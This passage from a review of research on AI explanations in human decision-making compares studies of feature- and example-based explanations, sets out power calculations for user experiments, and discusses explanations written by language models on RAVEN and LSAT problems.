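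The answer depends on how the bank scores decisions. Suppose a repaid loan earns one unit, a default costs two and a refusal earns nothing. Approving everyone then earns 0.10 units per applicant, and the ideal user, who refuses anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of default, earns 0.16. With these payoffs, an explanation could improve decisions much more.

The paper also proves that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal user who already sees the case and the prediction, because the explanation only reworks the same information. An explanation can therefore help only people who fall short of this ideal, for example because they misread the case or have too little time for it.

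Neighbouring cases do not help the ideal user, even when shown with their true outcomes, because that user already knows the general pattern. A loan officer does not know the pattern, so the proof does not rule out the benefit that Chen and colleagues saw.

Two further quantities concern real people. The first compares an ideal user who sees the whole case with one who sees only the decisions that people make without the explanation. The difference measures what people are missing, some of which may be in the explanation. The second, the behavioural value, is people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it.

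The researchers tried the method on chest X-rays and a decision about whether to carry out an invasive test. The X-ray and other patient data could add at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the score without them. Nearest neighbours contained more of this information than LIME or SHAP scores did, but none of the explanations added much to the doctors' decisions, which the researchers inferred from written X-ray reports. The researchers warn that a more informative explanation may not be the one that helps people most.

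### The fake reviews again

*Explanations are a Means to an End* applies the method to Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews. All the gains below are over seeing the AI's prediction alone:

| Added to the prediction | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of influential words | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Heatmap of random words | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

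All three gains are clearly above zero, but the differences between them are less certain. If the groups were equal in size, as in the original experiment, each difference has a margin of error of about 3 points. The real heatmap's 2-point lead over examples could easily be due to chance, and its 3-point lead over random highlighting is borderline.

The real heatmap and the similar reviews each contained 40–50% of the information that an ideal user could get from the review. Random highlighting, which was not meant to contain any, still produced 70% of the real heatmap's gain. The behavioural value also includes any gain from simply agreeing more often with a more accurate AI.

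The method gives a very different result for Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Four kinds of highlighting changed accuracy by between −2 points and +1 point. People were already good at this task, and the highlights contained almost no information that their decisions didn't already reflect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that a small pilot without explanations would have revealed this in advance. Studies therefore disagree partly because some tasks leave people much more room to improve than others.

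The paper also disputes Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. An explanation that can't be used this way may still appear more often with right predictions than with wrong ones, and a person could learn to use that pattern. The balanced feature scores in Chen and colleagues' study were such a signal, although people rarely noticed it.

### How the designs differ

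The experiments that compared examples with features also differed in many other ways:

| Experiment | Examples shown | Labels on the examples | AI right on cases seen | When the advice appeared | Data | More accurate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan | 2 | True outcome | About 87% | With the case | Text | No clear difference |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | Prediction and true outcome | 62.5% | With the case, in a second round | Tables, text | Examples |
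| Casolin and colleagues | 2 | None | 58% | After a first answer | Photographs | No clear difference |
| Cau and colleagues, stocks | 3 | Prediction | About 57% | With the case | Tables | No clear difference |
| Cau and Spano, loans | 3 | Prediction | 62.5% | With the case | Tables | No clear difference |
| Silva and colleagues | 3 | Answer that supported the AI's | 64% | With the case | Text | No clear difference |
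| Prinster and colleagues | 1 | Predicted diagnosis | 75% | After opening the X-ray | X-rays | Features |
| Du and colleagues | 1 | True outcome, always matching the prediction | 50% | After a first estimate | Tables | Not compared |
| Xu and colleagues, doctors | 3 | Predicted diagnosis | About 79% | Varied | Photographs | No clear difference |

Only Chen and colleagues showed people how the AI had done on similar cases, including its mistakes. Lai and Tan gave true labels without the AI's predictions, so participants couldn't see where it had gone wrong.

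Alufaisan and colleagues found that the AI accuracy people experienced predicted their own accuracy better than anything else measured, but it does not explain why Chen and colleagues' study and the X-ray study got opposite results. Both studies report decisions separately for right and wrong advice, so their results can be recalculated for a different AI accuracy, assuming people's success rates with each kind of advice stay the same. If Chen and colleagues' AI had been right 75% of the time, as in the X-ray study, examples would still have beaten features, by about 6 points instead of 9. If the X-ray AI had been right only 62.5% of the time, boxes would still have beaten typical X-rays, by about 4 points instead of 5.

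The workflow is unlikely to explain the disagreement either, because people in both studies saw the case before they saw the advice. The type of data could matter, since one study used X-rays and the other used tables and short texts, but even among studies that used photographs, results have gone in both directions.

### Reasoning cues

Sivaraman and colleagues discuss the same two studies in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. They treat a screen as a collection of cues, separate pieces of information that can each influence a person's thinking. Two screens may both count as "example-based" and still share few cues.

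Sivaraman and colleagues point to three differences between the studies. Chen and colleagues showed more than one example, while Prinster and colleagues showed one. Chen and colleagues' examples also revealed whether the AI had been right. The feature-based explanation in Prinster and colleagues' X-ray study directed attention to one region, while the one in Chen and colleagues' study gave every feature equal visual weight. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that neither study can show that one kind of explanation is better in itself.

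Judging by the published counts, the AI's record on the neighbours explains most of Chen and colleagues' result. People caught 20 of the 23 mistakes that came with two misjudged neighbours, but only about a quarter of the rest. If they had also caught only a quarter of those 23, accuracy with examples would have been 64% instead of 71%. Accuracy with features was 62.5%. This cue therefore accounts for nearly 7 points of the 9-point gap between examples and features. The estimate is rough, because the 23 decisions may have been easier for other reasons.

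The number of examples seems to matter mainly through the same cue. When the AI had misjudged just one of the two neighbours, people caught 5 of its 22 mistakes, no better than when it had judged both correctly. A single example, even with its true outcome shown, might therefore have been too little to make them doubt the AI. Showing more examples without outcomes gave no advantage in the loan or stock experiments.

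The highlighted region explains less of the disagreement. It fits the two X-rays that accounted for half of the boxes' lead when the advice was right, but the other half remained without them. Chen and colleagues gave words with larger LIME scores stronger colours, so the features did not have quite equal weight, and the colours distracted some participants from the biography itself. Directing attention can help or harm, depending on whether the highlighted part decides the case.

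Sivaraman and colleagues' own sessions with intensive-care doctors offer a little support for this. A list of a patient's unusual features visibly influenced the doctors' reasoning, but a list of the features the patient shared with similar patients did not. The screen flagged one patient's history of heart-valve disease, and four of the five doctors who saw this looked for further signs, decided the problem had resolved and judged that the patient could tolerate more fluids.

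Their argument that expertise cannot be the whole explanation is less convincing. They note that both studies included people with different levels of expertise. But Chen and colleagues had only 26 participants, none of whom did a task from their own profession, while everyone in the X-ray study was a physician.

The larger weakness is that the account was proposed after the results were known. Any difference between two screens can be called a cue, so some cue will always be available to explain a disagreement. Sivaraman and colleagues propose a proper test, removing one system's cues one at a time. For Chen and colleagues' screen, that would mean removing the true outcomes, then the AI's predictions, then one of the neighbours.

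### How small a difference an experiment can detect

Some of the disagreement needs no explanation beyond small samples. For two groups of equal size, the smallest gap that an experiment will detect 80% of the time, at the usual 0.05 level, is

gap = 2.8 × s × √(2 ÷ n)

Here n is the number of people in each group and s is the standard deviation of their scores. Cau and Spano's loan experiment had about 48 people per group, who each made eight decisions. A person who is right about half the time will score anywhere from two to six out of eight through luck alone, and this luck gives s a value of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 8), or 17.7 percentage points. The gap is then

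2.8 × 17.7 × √(2 ÷ 48) = 10.1 points

An explanation that raised accuracy by 5 points would be useful to a bank, but this experiment would probably have missed it. At the stricter 0.01 level that Cau and Spano used for their planned tests, the smallest gap the experiment could reliably detect rises to about 12 points.

Even 10 points is slightly optimistic, because people also differ in ability. In Casolin and colleagues' bird experiment, final scores varied more than luck alone would produce, which implies that participants' abilities had a standard deviation of at least 9 points. If loan participants differ as much, s is about 20 and the gap is about 11 points.

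Small experiments also disagree by chance. Suppose the true advantage of features over examples is 3 points. In an experiment of this size, the measured difference has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so about one experiment in five would put examples ahead. A difference would need to reach about 7 points to be significant, so any significant advantage measured for features would be more than twice the true one.

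An experiment needs fewer people if each person makes more decisions, up to a point. Detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 250 people per group if each makes eight decisions, and about 100 if each makes 32. Testing four versions of Chen and colleagues' screen with eight decisions per person would therefore take about 1,000 people. Detecting Haag's average effect of 0.09 would take more than 1,900 people per group. These estimates depend on the cases being a fair sample, and eight fixed applications may not be one.

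### Explanations written by language models

Most of the experiments above used explanations with a fixed form. A language model can mix forms in one paragraph, for example by mentioning Carla's ten months in her job, comparing her with past applicants and stating a rule about large loans. The results for features, examples and rules may not apply to such mixed explanations.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested written explanations on two kinds of problem. In RAVEN puzzles, people work out which pattern completes a grid. The other problems were logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Students solved ten problems with an AI that was right on six of them, in groups of 20:

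| Added to the AI's answer | RAVEN, wrong answers corrected | LSAT, wrong answers corrected | LSAT, right answers followed | LSAT, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not significantly different | 27.5% | 62.5% | 48.5% |
| Text by a language model | 16.2% | 47.5% | 89.2% | 72.5% |
| Text by an expert | Not tested | 36.2% | 68.3% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 37.5% | 35.0% | 55.0% | 47.0% |

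On the LSAT questions, the language model's text explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 points compared with the answer alone, and people scored well above the AI's own 60%. They followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Few explanations in the earlier experiments helped people do both.

On the puzzles, people who worked alone were right 24.6% of the time, and those with any form of AI help were right 53.5–60.5% of the time. Adding text, a heatmap or probabilities to the AI's answer did not significantly improve accuracy. In another experiment, 27 students saw each puzzle first by itself, then with the AI's answer and finally with an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% at first, 49.8% with the answer and 48.8% with the explanation, although the explanation made them more confident.

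Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal problem better than a visual one. Explanations of the verbal problem may also be easier to check. A reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question, and a wrong answer may come with a step that visibly fails, while checking a description of shapes means translating it back into the picture. The two tasks also used different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzle text and ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT, so the difference could come from the quality of the writing. Stronger models have since replaced both.

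By the formula above, an experiment with 20 people per group and ten problems each can reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more, so text or probabilities could have helped by 5 or 10 points on the puzzles without the results showing it. The LSAT gain is much larger than 14 points, though it concerns only ten questions. The paper also prints the same test statistic for LSAT accuracy and LSAT error correction, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

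A loan decision does not closely resemble either task. The application is easy to put into words, like an LSAT question, but reasoning cannot prove that Carla will repay. Laypeople in Xu and colleagues' skin-cancer experiment could not check the answer either, and text written by a language model may have magnified the effect of both right and wrong advice. A persuasive paragraph about Carla could plausibly have the same effect on a loan officer.
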